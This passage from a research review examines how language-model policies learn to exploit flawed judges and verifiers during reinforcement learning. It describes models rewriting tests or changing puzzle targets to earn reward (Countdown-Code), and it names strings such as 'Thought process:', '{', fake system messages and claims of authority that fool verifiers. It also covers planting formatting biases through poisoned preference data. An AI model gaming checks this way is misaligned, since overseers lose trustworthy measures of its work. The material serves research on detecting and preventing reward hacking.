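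The near-identical format results also raise the possibility that the bonus did not spread the format. The clean judge may already have rewarded a three-part structure. A run with α = 0 would settle this. The researchers trained a policy on VerInstruct without a bonus, but they report only its benchmark scores, not how often it used the format.

In Wang and colleagues' figures, the lexical bias had both the lower odds ratio and the earlier onset at α = 0.3 and α = 1.0. This contradicts their conclusion that a lower ratio goes with a later onset at every value of α. With ratios from the first 30 steps, the bias with the lower ratio had the earlier onset at all three values. The ratio for a single setting also varied by about 0.1 between runs, as much as most of the gaps between the four higher ratios in the main experiment. The results support only a coarse distinction between self-praise,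 which the policy exploited much later, and the other biases. Self-praise had a ratio of about 0.55, so it was clearly less common in good responses than in bad ones.

Magnitude is a poor guide here to which bias a policy will exploit sooner. The format bias at α = 1.0 had its onset at step 262, while the lexical bias at α = 0.3 had its onset at step 133, even though its bonus was less than a third as large. Within the lexical setting, however, magnitude correctly predicted the order of the three onsets. An audit of bias magnitude might therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one flaw than for comparing different flaws.

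The test can't show whether a bias's magnitude predicts if the policy will exploit it, because the policy exploited both biases at every α. Repeating the two unexploited settings with a larger bonus would have been more informative. Wang and colleagues also report only one training run per configuration, so some of the differences in onset may be due to chance, and all the runs used the same small policy.

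Real judges differ from CHERRL in ways that could make their biases easier or harder for a policy to exploit. A natural length bias may reward every extra sentence a little, so training can increase length gradually, whereas a yes-or-no bonus adds nothing to the reward until the detector recognises the feature. Real judges also have many biases, and exploiting one may stop the exploitation of another from spreading. Experiments with a single planted bias can't measure this effect.

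### Biases planted through preference data

Researchers can plant a less artificial bias by altering a reward model's training data. *RRM* (2024) added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in its training data, then used best-of-N selection to compare an ordinary reward model with one designed to ignore such artefacts. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that far less altered data can be enough to plant a bias.

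They started with 71,600 preference pairs, after removing those with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which both responses had the same content and the preferred one had the formatting. For the audit, they used 200 more pairs of this kind for each feature, and counted how often the trained reward model preferred the formatted version:

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
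|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | | 79.5% |

About 100 biased pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists, and about 500 were enough for bold text. These biases are realistic in size, since four of the public preference models Zhang and colleagues tested chose the bold version in more than 95% of pairs.

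The next stage combined the two biases in one reward model, which preferred bold text in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%. Best-of-N selection amplified both only modestly. Choosing the best of 256 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the share with bold text from 43% to 52% and the share with lists from 57% to 64%.

Training had a much larger effect. The experiment started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text and compared PPO with two forms of DPO. Offline DPO learned only from the starting policy's responses. Iterative DPO used the same number of judge scores over three rounds, with new responses from the updated policy in each round.

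| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

All three runs used the same judge, so an audit of it would have given the same result for each, yet the final share of bold text ranged from 4% to 27%. The two methods that kept scoring fresh responses amplified it most. Bold text spread even though it started in only one response in 270. If rarity explains the two unexploited settings in CHERRL, those features were probably much rarer than that, or the bonus spread them less efficiently.

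The audit also measured almost equal preference rates for bold text and lists, but iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of lists by only 3.4. The biases may have differed in magnitude, which a preference rate does not measure.

The planted pairs may not account for the whole rise. Two of the same researchers had earlier helped train another model with iterative DPO, from the same starting policy but with a reward model that had no planted bias. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any policy in the table. Zhang and colleagues report no PPO or iterative DPO run with their own unaltered reward model. Such a run would have shown how much the planted pairs added. The problem would not have been visible in overall quality scores, because iterative DPO also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark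 from 10% to 33%.

The researchers then tried to remove formatting biases from a reward model by adding a training term that penalises correlation between its scores and the amount of formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. They did not train a policy against the corrected model, and passing the paired test is only weak evidence that a policy would not learn to add formatting. Their reward model with no biased pairs had also been close to neutral on lists, at 51%, but best-of-N selection with it still made lists more common.

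## Experiments that vary how often the policy produces a flaw

Experiments with planted biases control what the judge rewards, but not how often the policy writes it. Wang and colleagues could therefore only suspect that rarity was the reason the policy did not exploit the bias in two of their eight settings. Lyu and colleagues instead used existing judges with their own flaws, and changed how often the policy wrote the responses that trigger those flaws.

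### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a worthless response only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. *Exposure* is the product of those two rates. One is the *propensity* $\hat{p}$, the share of the starting policy's responses that match a given pattern. The other is the judge's FPR for that pattern. With $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

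$$N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Lyu and colleagues' runs have 256 responses per step, and the exposures below are all in this form, as rewarded exploits per step.

Suppose one pattern makes up 4% of the policy's 256 responses per step and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. It receives 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1, rewards per step. Another pattern makes up only 0.3% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it receives about 0.7 rewards per step. If exploitation begins after roughly 300 rewards, the common pattern reaches that total at about step 98 and the rare one at about step 434. An audit of the judge alone would have rated the rare pattern as three times as dangerous, yet a 300-step run would end before the policy exploited it.

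The figure of 300 matches a check in which an artificial judge accepted every answer that the policy did not put in a box. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In practice, the rewards come faster over time, because each one makes the policy produce the pattern more often.

### Seeding 14 patterns into the policy

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never writes worthless patterns by default. When the researchers trained it against a vulnerable judge without first modifying it, it produced five of these patterns in 76,800 responses and exploited none.

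They therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, some of which they had replaced with worthless strings. Thirteen of the 14 patterns came from Huang and colleagues, and the other, "Thought process:", came from Zhao and colleagues.

The patterns were randomly split into three groups. For one starting policy, each pattern in the first group made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, each in the second 1.2%, and each in the third 4.0%. The doses were then rotated among the groups for two more starting policies, so that every pattern had every dose once (a Latin square). Because a judge's FPR for a string doesn't depend on the dose, the design separates the effect of propensity from everything else about a pattern. However, the design is less realistic because worthless strings filled about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

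The researchers measured the propensities by drawing 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned policy on each set of problems. The propensities ranked in the same order as the doses. The researchers also measured each judge's FPR on the exact strings and recorded every exposure before training.

The researchers used seven judges. The four core judges were the tuned and untuned verifiers from Huang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and a small version of xVerify. The researchers held back the other three, General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to test whether the results carried over to them. They also prepared a set of hard problems, which the policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven.

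The 36 main runs were 24 with the core judges (four judges, two problem sets, three starting policies), nine with the other judges on hard problems, and three controls without seeding. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty.

### Which pattern the policy exploited first

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 runs, all of them on hard problems. In all 12, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure:

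| Score | Runs in which the first exploited pattern had the highest score | AUROC, core runs | Rank correlation with onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 | −0.84 |
| FPR | 6 of 12 | 0.937 | −0.43 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 | −0.51 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with all the core runs pooled. When the researchers used a judge's low accuracy on ordinary responses as the warning sign, the AUROC was 0.379, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. A judge's accuracy gives all 14 patterns in a run the same score, so it cannot show which of them the policy will exploit.

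Pooling makes the task easy, because many of the comparisons involve strings that the judge nearly always rejects. FPR alone reaches an AUROC of 0.937, which leaves little room for measuring propensity to improve the score. The core runs contain 336 combinations of run and pattern, of which the policy exploited nine. An exploited pattern has on average about 21 unexploited ones above it when ranked by FPR, and about nine when ranked by exposure. For a developer who wants to know which flaw to fix first, the count of 12 against six is more informative.

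The size of that advantage depends on how the researchers set the doses, which they spread over a factor of 13, independently of FPR. If every pattern had had the same propensity, exposure and FPR would have given the same ranking. If natural propensities vary by factors of thousands, FPR alone would probably do worse than it did here. The result of six in 12 therefore doesn't estimate how often an FPR audit would succeed in an ordinary training run.

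The 12 runs also started from only three policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The results do not show that multiplying the two rates is exactly right, because raising the propensity to any power from 0.46 to 1.66 before multiplying would have picked out the same 12 patterns.

Exposure also helped predict when exploitation began. The onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, and by then the pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. To predict whether exploitation would happen, the researchers used a threshold of 1.92, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the core runs. Predictions based on this threshold were correct in eight of nine runs with the three held-back judges. Qwen3.6, for example, accepts "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. The researchers predicted no exploitation for the starting policy in which "{" had the lowest dose, and none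 occurred.

That threshold depends partly on the length of the runs. According to the timing formula, a pattern with an exposure of 1 would need about 280 steps, so a longer run would probably have a lower threshold.

### Runs in which the forecasts disagree

Six further runs used a lighter dose. The researchers seeded only two patterns into each starting policy, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either FPR or propensity alone pointed to the other. Before training, they recorded the expected winner and a 90% window for its onset. In the table, each bracket gives propensity, FPR and exposure:

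| Judge | Exploited first | Other pattern | Predicted onset | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (2.1%, 61%, 3.3) | Empty justification (0.6%, 90%, 1.4) | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (2.2%, 61%, 3.4) | Empty justification (0.4%, 90%, 0.9) | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.5%, 69%, 4.3) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%, 1.5) | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
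| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.6%, 69%, 4.6) | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%, 1.2) | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty justification (1.4%, 90%, 3.2) | Fake system message (1.9%, 30%, 1.4) | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty justification (1.6%, 90%, 3.7) | Fake system message (2.0%, 30%, 1.6) | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

In every run, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and propensity alone would have done so in the last two. The timing forecasts were weaker. Every onset fell inside its predicted window, but each window's upper bound was about three and a half times its lower bound, and every onset came earlier than the central prediction.

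The researchers trained a policy only if the predicted winner's exposure was at least 1.3 times the runner-up's and the prediction held in at least 90% of simulated repeats of the measurements. They dropped one pair of patterns that could not meet the second condition. In all six training runs, the higher exposure was more than twice the lower one, so the result provides little evidence about near-ties.

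Four other runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern, to imitate a developer who patches one flaw after an audit. The researchers again recorded their predictions. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before, as expected from its exposure. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy switched to another flaw. In one of these runs, that flaw was the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as predicted.

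The remaining forecast, with Qwen2.5-Math as the judge, failed. The fake system message had the highest exposure of the unblocked patterns, but the policy never used it and instead exploited the claim of authority, which ranked third. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four blocked runs, propensity in two and FPR in none.

### Why an accepted exploit may gain nothing

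The judge accepted the fake system message 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of everything the policy wrote. Under GRPO, a response gains only if it does better than others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, an accepted response has an advantage proportional to $1-q$, and a rejected one has an advantage proportional to $-q$. The average for a pattern is then proportional to

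$$\text{FPR}\,(1-q) - (1-\text{FPR})\,q = \text{FPR} - q$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards and multiplying by propensity gives what Lyu and colleagues call the expected-advantage score:

$$\hat{p}\,\frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The difference $\text{FPR} - q_0$ was 0.04 for the fake system message and 0.35 for the claim of authority, so each sample of the claim of authority moved the policy roughly nine times as far.

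The correction can reverse a ranking by exposure. In the worked example, the common pattern had an FPR of 30% and the rare one 90%. If the judge accepts 26% of all responses, then before the shared division the common pattern scores 0.04 × (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.0016 and the rare one scores 0.003 × (0.90 − 0.26) = 0.0019. Exposure includes the common pattern's rewards but omits its rejections, which push the policy away from it.

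However, the refined score would not have corrected the failed forecast. It correctly gives the fake system message a lower score, but it ranks the empty justification first and the claim of authority second. The six two-pattern runs also cannot show whether the refined score is better than exposure, because the researchers trained only policies for which the two scores agreed.

### Easy and hard problems

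In each of twelve pairs of core runs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by the value of each reward. In a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of

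$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the three vulnerable core judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems, which gives each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of responses to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. The advantage for an accepted exploit was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

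That factor alone is too small to explain why an exposure of 9.4 had no effect when 1.92 was enough elsewhere. The difference $\text{FPR} - q$ explains more. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does far better than the average response to a hard problem, but slightly worse than the average response to an easy one. The expected-advantage score accounts for this and has an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs. Most of its improvement over exposure comes from the easy problems.

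The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which confounds the comparison. The judges' acceptance rates differed by a similar amount among problems from a single source, but the researchers did not train on a single-source set.

Seeding largely held propensity constant here, but in ordinary training difficulty may also raise it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured this without training by having five language models play versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle with built-in ways to cheat. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent with each increase in difficulty. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, *CATCH* (2026), a testbed for coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, also found that initial propensity and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation emerges.

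Easy tasks are not always protective, however. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company's researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts that met a list of requirements, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". They varied how the visible requirements counted towards the reward:

| Visible task | Visible score | Step at which half the responses earn the bonus |
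|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread faster when the visible task was impossible or trivial than when the policy could gradually improve at it. If every response gets the same visible score, only the bonus makes their rewards differ.

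The two experiments reward exploits differently, which probably explains the contrast. A worthless answer that a verifier wrongly accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so it has no advantage when most answers are correct. The word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task score, so a good response with the word always scores higher than an equally good one without it. Lyu and colleagues' result may therefore hold for yes-or-no verifiers but not for reward models or rubric judges, whose biases often work like a bonus.

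### How one exploit replaces another

Exposure describes the starting policy, and the ranking can change once the first exploit has spread. In six of the runs above, the policy later exploited a second pattern, and each time the judge had a higher FPR for it than for the first.

In three of the four two-pattern runs where FPR alone had wrongly predicted which pattern would reach onset first, the pattern with the higher FPR reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other and had replaced it by step 300. FPR was therefore a better predictor than exposure of what the policy would be writing at the end of those three runs.

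The group average explains the reversal. Qwen2.5-7B accepts "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At the start it accepted 21% to 22% of all responses, so both patterns did much better than average, and "{" spread first because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" fills most of every group, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%, so writing "{" no longer brings an advantage, while "Thought process:" is still 17 points above the average.

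A takeover also requires the policy to keep writing the second pattern. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the empty justification 90% of the time and the claim of authority only 61% of the time. But by then the policy had stopped writing the empty justification, and the claim of authority stayed in place.

Early counts of rewarded errors can mislead in another way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied verifiers that wrongly accept numerical answers close to the correct one. When the researchers halved the range of accepted errors and put all of it on one side of the correct answer, training went worse, especially for an OLMo policy. The narrower range presumably let through fewer wrong answers at the start, so this verifier would have seemed safer if judged by exposure. But it accepted errors in only one direction, which the researchers suggest pushed the policy towards systematic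 over- or underestimation.

### The tuned and untuned verifiers again

Huang and colleagues' policy exploited their tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was tuned from. They guessed that the policy was too weak to exploit the untuned verifier. Lyu and colleagues' runs count against that explanation. Their policy was much smaller, at 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but it exploited the untuned verifier when trained from one of three starting policies. It exploited the tuned verifier when trained from any of the three, even though that verifier was again more accurate on ordinary responses (98% against 93%).

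The earlier audit averaged over families of strings, which made the verifiers look similar. On answers made up of symbols, the rates were 24% for the untuned verifier and 30% for the tuned one. Lyu and colleagues measured 13% and 63% on the single string "{", and 37% and 61% on "Thought process:".

A better FPR audit therefore resolves much of the puzzle. Both verifiers were used to train the same starting policies, so differences in propensity cannot explain why the tuned verifier did worse. Propensity does help explain why runs with the untuned verifier differed from each other. The untuned verifier's highest exposure passed 1.92 for only one starting policy, which later exploited it.

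The rerun does not show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because Lyu and colleagues kept the original prompts, which also differed between the two verifiers.

### Natural rates

Seeding let Lyu and colleagues test causes, but developers will rarely train a policy to write "Thought process:" on purpose. Exploits of this kind do appear without seeding, as they did in the policies trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

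The number of samples may explain why these results differ. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million responses by the time exploitation began, nearly 50 times the 76,800 in an entire run by Lyu and colleagues. Before seeding, the smaller policy wrote a worthless pattern about once in 9,000 responses. At that rate, the pattern would appear about 400 times in 3.7 million responses and about eight times in 76,800.

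This comparison is rough because the policies and problems differ and because batch size has two opposing effects. A larger batch contains more examples of a rare exploit, but each reward typically has less influence on an update that averages over the batch. Lyu and colleagues always used 256 responses per step, so their threshold of 1.92 may not apply to other batch sizes. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), more responses per prompt could make exploitation start earlier, but a higher initial rate of exploitation did not necessarily do so.

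Prime Intellect's experiments tested natural propensities more directly. The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. A simple program checked for the word, so every occurrence counted, and propensity was the main difference between runs:

| Word | Share of initial responses with the word | Step at which half the responses have it |
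|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (48% at step 100) |

Every word spread, including one that initially appeared in about one in 600 responses. Prime Intellect concludes that no rewarded feature is safe, however rare it is, but the experiment supports this only down to the rates it tested.

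The delays don't follow Lyu and colleagues' rule that five times the propensity should mean a fifth of the delay. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight", but its delay was 11 steps instead of 18. This is probably because common words start to multiply at once. If a word's share grows by a constant factor per step, multiplying its starting share by five saves the same number of steps, whatever that share was. The policy must first happen to write a rare word often enough for training to act on it, so the delay for rare words is closer to inversely proportional to their starting share. The rates for the rarest words are also uncertain. All six measured rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 responses and "copper" twice.

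Some policies can find exploits but seldom use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit these problems very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. The researchers also fine-tuned several models on examples of half of the exploits and tested them on the other half. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without the prompt, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. An audit based on prompting policies to find flaws would have given these two models about the same score.

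### Seeding by accident

Fine-tuning data can unintentionally make a policy produce a flaw more often. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to solve a puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and the test that checks it is in a second file. The model can edit both files, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the test or changing the target. A hidden check against the original puzzle provides the gold label.

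Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the others before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning.

Removing the cheating examples gives the clearest evidence that they caused the cheating. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went through the same reinforcement learning, almost never cheated, and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

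The same examples had little effect on some other models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at any point, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. All the fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with cheating rates close to zero, so a small sample of their responses at that stage would probably not have revealed which would later cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. All three of the small models they tested began to cheat later with the 5% set than with the other two. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheating examples affected only the timing, and the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with every set. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final cheating rate, which was about 19% with the 5% set and 45% to 52% with the other two.

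Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions cheated less even though they were trained on some examples of cheating, probably because at least 80% of their examples showed honest solutions. Fine-tuning changed both how often the model cheated at the start and how well it could solve the puzzles, and exposure measures only how often it cheated at the start.

The fine-tuning examples may also influence which flaw a policy exploits. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data. But the two models also differ in size, so only a comparison within one model could show whether the data caused the difference.

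## Preregistered tests of audits made before training

A measure that explains finished training runs may still fail on new ones, because researchers can try several measures and keep the one that fits. Preregistration limits this by having researchers write down, before collecting data, what they will measure, how they will analyse it and which results would count against their predictions. Lyu and colleagues preregistered forecasts for ten of their runs. Two other studies preregistered larger parts of their designs and tested audits of very different judges.

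### A weak test suite and a strong one

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write short Python programs. The judge was a test suite, which runs each program on example inputs and rewards it only if every output is right. MBPP, a public set of programming tasks, has only about three tests per task, so some wrong programs can pass. Its extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task, which Zhang used as the gold label.

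With two test suites for the same tasks, Zhang could compare training runs that differed only in the judge. Every run trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, without a KL penalty. Half the runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and half rewarded programs that passed the extra tests, with five random seeds for each suite. Zhang evaluated the policies on 292 other tasks.

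Before any training, Zhang audited each task by sampling 16 programs from the model and running the weak and strong test suites on them. A task's *leakiness* is the share of programs passing the weak tests that fail the strong ones. If ten of the 16 programs pass the weak tests and four of those fail the strong tests, the leakiness is 40%.

The preregistration fixed the tasks, the numbers of seeds and steps, and the largest acceptable loss in held-out performance, 1.5 percentage points. It also required a hand check of 24 false positives before the main runs. The check failed because in eight cases the verdict depended on properties of the test suites. A replacement check also failed, and the figures in Zhang's own plan implied only about a 1% chance of passing it. Zhang published both failures and replaced the samples with a review of every false positive.

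### Where the false rewards fell

The audit predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards. In the runs with weak tests, a task's leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded programs that were false positives (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85, over 216 tasks). The correlation was 0.79 after controlling for difficulty, so difficulty explained little of the relationship. On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

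Sixteen samples can still miss a leak, especially on a task that the model rarely solves. If only one sample passes the weak tests and it happens to be correct, the measured leakiness is zero, but the true figure could be almost anything. Responses from training later revealed false positives on 74 tasks that the audit had rated clean. These misses mattered little overall because most false rewards came from a few tasks. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false rewards.

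Errors in the gold label may have raised the correlation. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that only 48% of the programs were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. In one task, a bug in the reference solution gave 48 of the 102 extra tests wrong expected answers. Such a task looks leaky both in the audit and during training, even if the policy's programs are correct.

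### Errors the model already made

False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The audit's estimate was 15.3%. The policy received false rewards throughout training, but this does not count as exploitation because the false-positive share showed no clear trend.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. To test this, Zhang looked at 11 tasks on which the trained policies repeatedly produced a characteristic wrong output. Zhang sampled new programs for these tasks from the untrained models and kept the false positives, which passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among these false positives as among those from the trained policies. Two other ways of counting gave seven and ten tasks.

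The false positives also didn't look like a learned trick. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs that were actually wrong were different, and a search of the full set found no attempts to tamper with the tests.

GRPO partly explains this, because a wrong program that passes gets no more reward than a correct one in the same group. In about 12% of the groups with any reward, however, every rewarded program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the strong tests. Training could have spread these errors to other tasks, but Zhang found no sign that it did.

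Exploitation might take longer to appear, so Zhang preregistered 800-step runs with two other models, using three seeds for each model and judge. The share of groups in which only false positives earned a reward did not clearly grow in any of the 12 runs. For deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the run. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it had only about a 37% chance of detecting a rise of four points.

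Given the flat trend, the correlation of 0.80 shows that a small sample can locate errors that a policy will keep making. It provides little evidence about whether the same audit could forecast a change in the policy's behaviour, because that behaviour barely changed in these runs.

### False rewards and harm

Policies trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the strong tests, but ended only 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang set in advance.

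Zhang concludes that the audit predicts "exposure, not final damage". Here "exposure" means where false rewards will occur, which differs from Lyu and colleagues' count of rewarded exploits per step. A developer can use the audit to decide which tests to repair and to recognise that the training reward overstates the policy's skill, but not to predict how much worse the policy will be at programming.

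Leakiness also did not reliably predict which tasks would show harm. On held-out tasks that the audit rated leaky, the Qwen policy trained with weak tests ended 1.6 points behind the one trained with strong tests, but the deepseek policy trained with weak tests ended 1.4 points ahead. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the Qwen data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the Qwen gap.

The bound on harm looks less reassuring when compared with the benefit of training. Both Qwen policies improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and about 1.7 points on HumanEval+, the other held-out set. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. These small gains also left little room for the choice of judge to make a difference.

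Zhang registered the whole design again for the deepseek and Llama models before collecting any of their data, and named deepseek as the one that would decide whether the findings had replicated. It passed all three criteria:

| Model | Correlation of leakiness with false rewards | False-positive share, flagged minus other tasks | Genuinely wrong share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
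| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 63% |

Llama's 63% is the least certain figure in the last column, because Zhang reviewed that model's false positives least thoroughly.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied judges that policies learn to exploit. Each judge is a prompted language model that is given a GSM8K problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and classifies the final answer as correct or incorrect. The reward is a rescaled measure of how strongly the judge favours "yes" over "no" when asked if the answer is correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such judges score how plausible a solution looks. In Zhou's experiments, a model trained on its own verdicts raised its acceptance rate from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed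 at about 20%.

Wang tested whether the speed and extent of exploitation depend on the judge itself or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang paired policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. To separate the two explanations, some of the 12 pairs have similar capability gaps but different judges. Each pair had two to four training runs of 150 to 250 steps, using GRPO with no KL penalty.

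For the audit, Wang sampled eight solutions to each of 256 problems from the starting policy. Wang then calculated the judge's AUC, the same measure as Lyu and colleagues' AUROC, to see how well the judge's scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones.

Wang then set an acceptance threshold for each pair, so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at step 0, and tracked its false-positive rate during training. The *depth* of exploitation is the rise in this rate as a share of the largest possible rise, averaged over steps 101 to 150. If the rate goes from 20% to 60%, the depth is 40/80, or 0.5. In the table, onset is the typical step at which this measure first reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows:

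| Judge | Policy | AUC | Onset | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
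| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |

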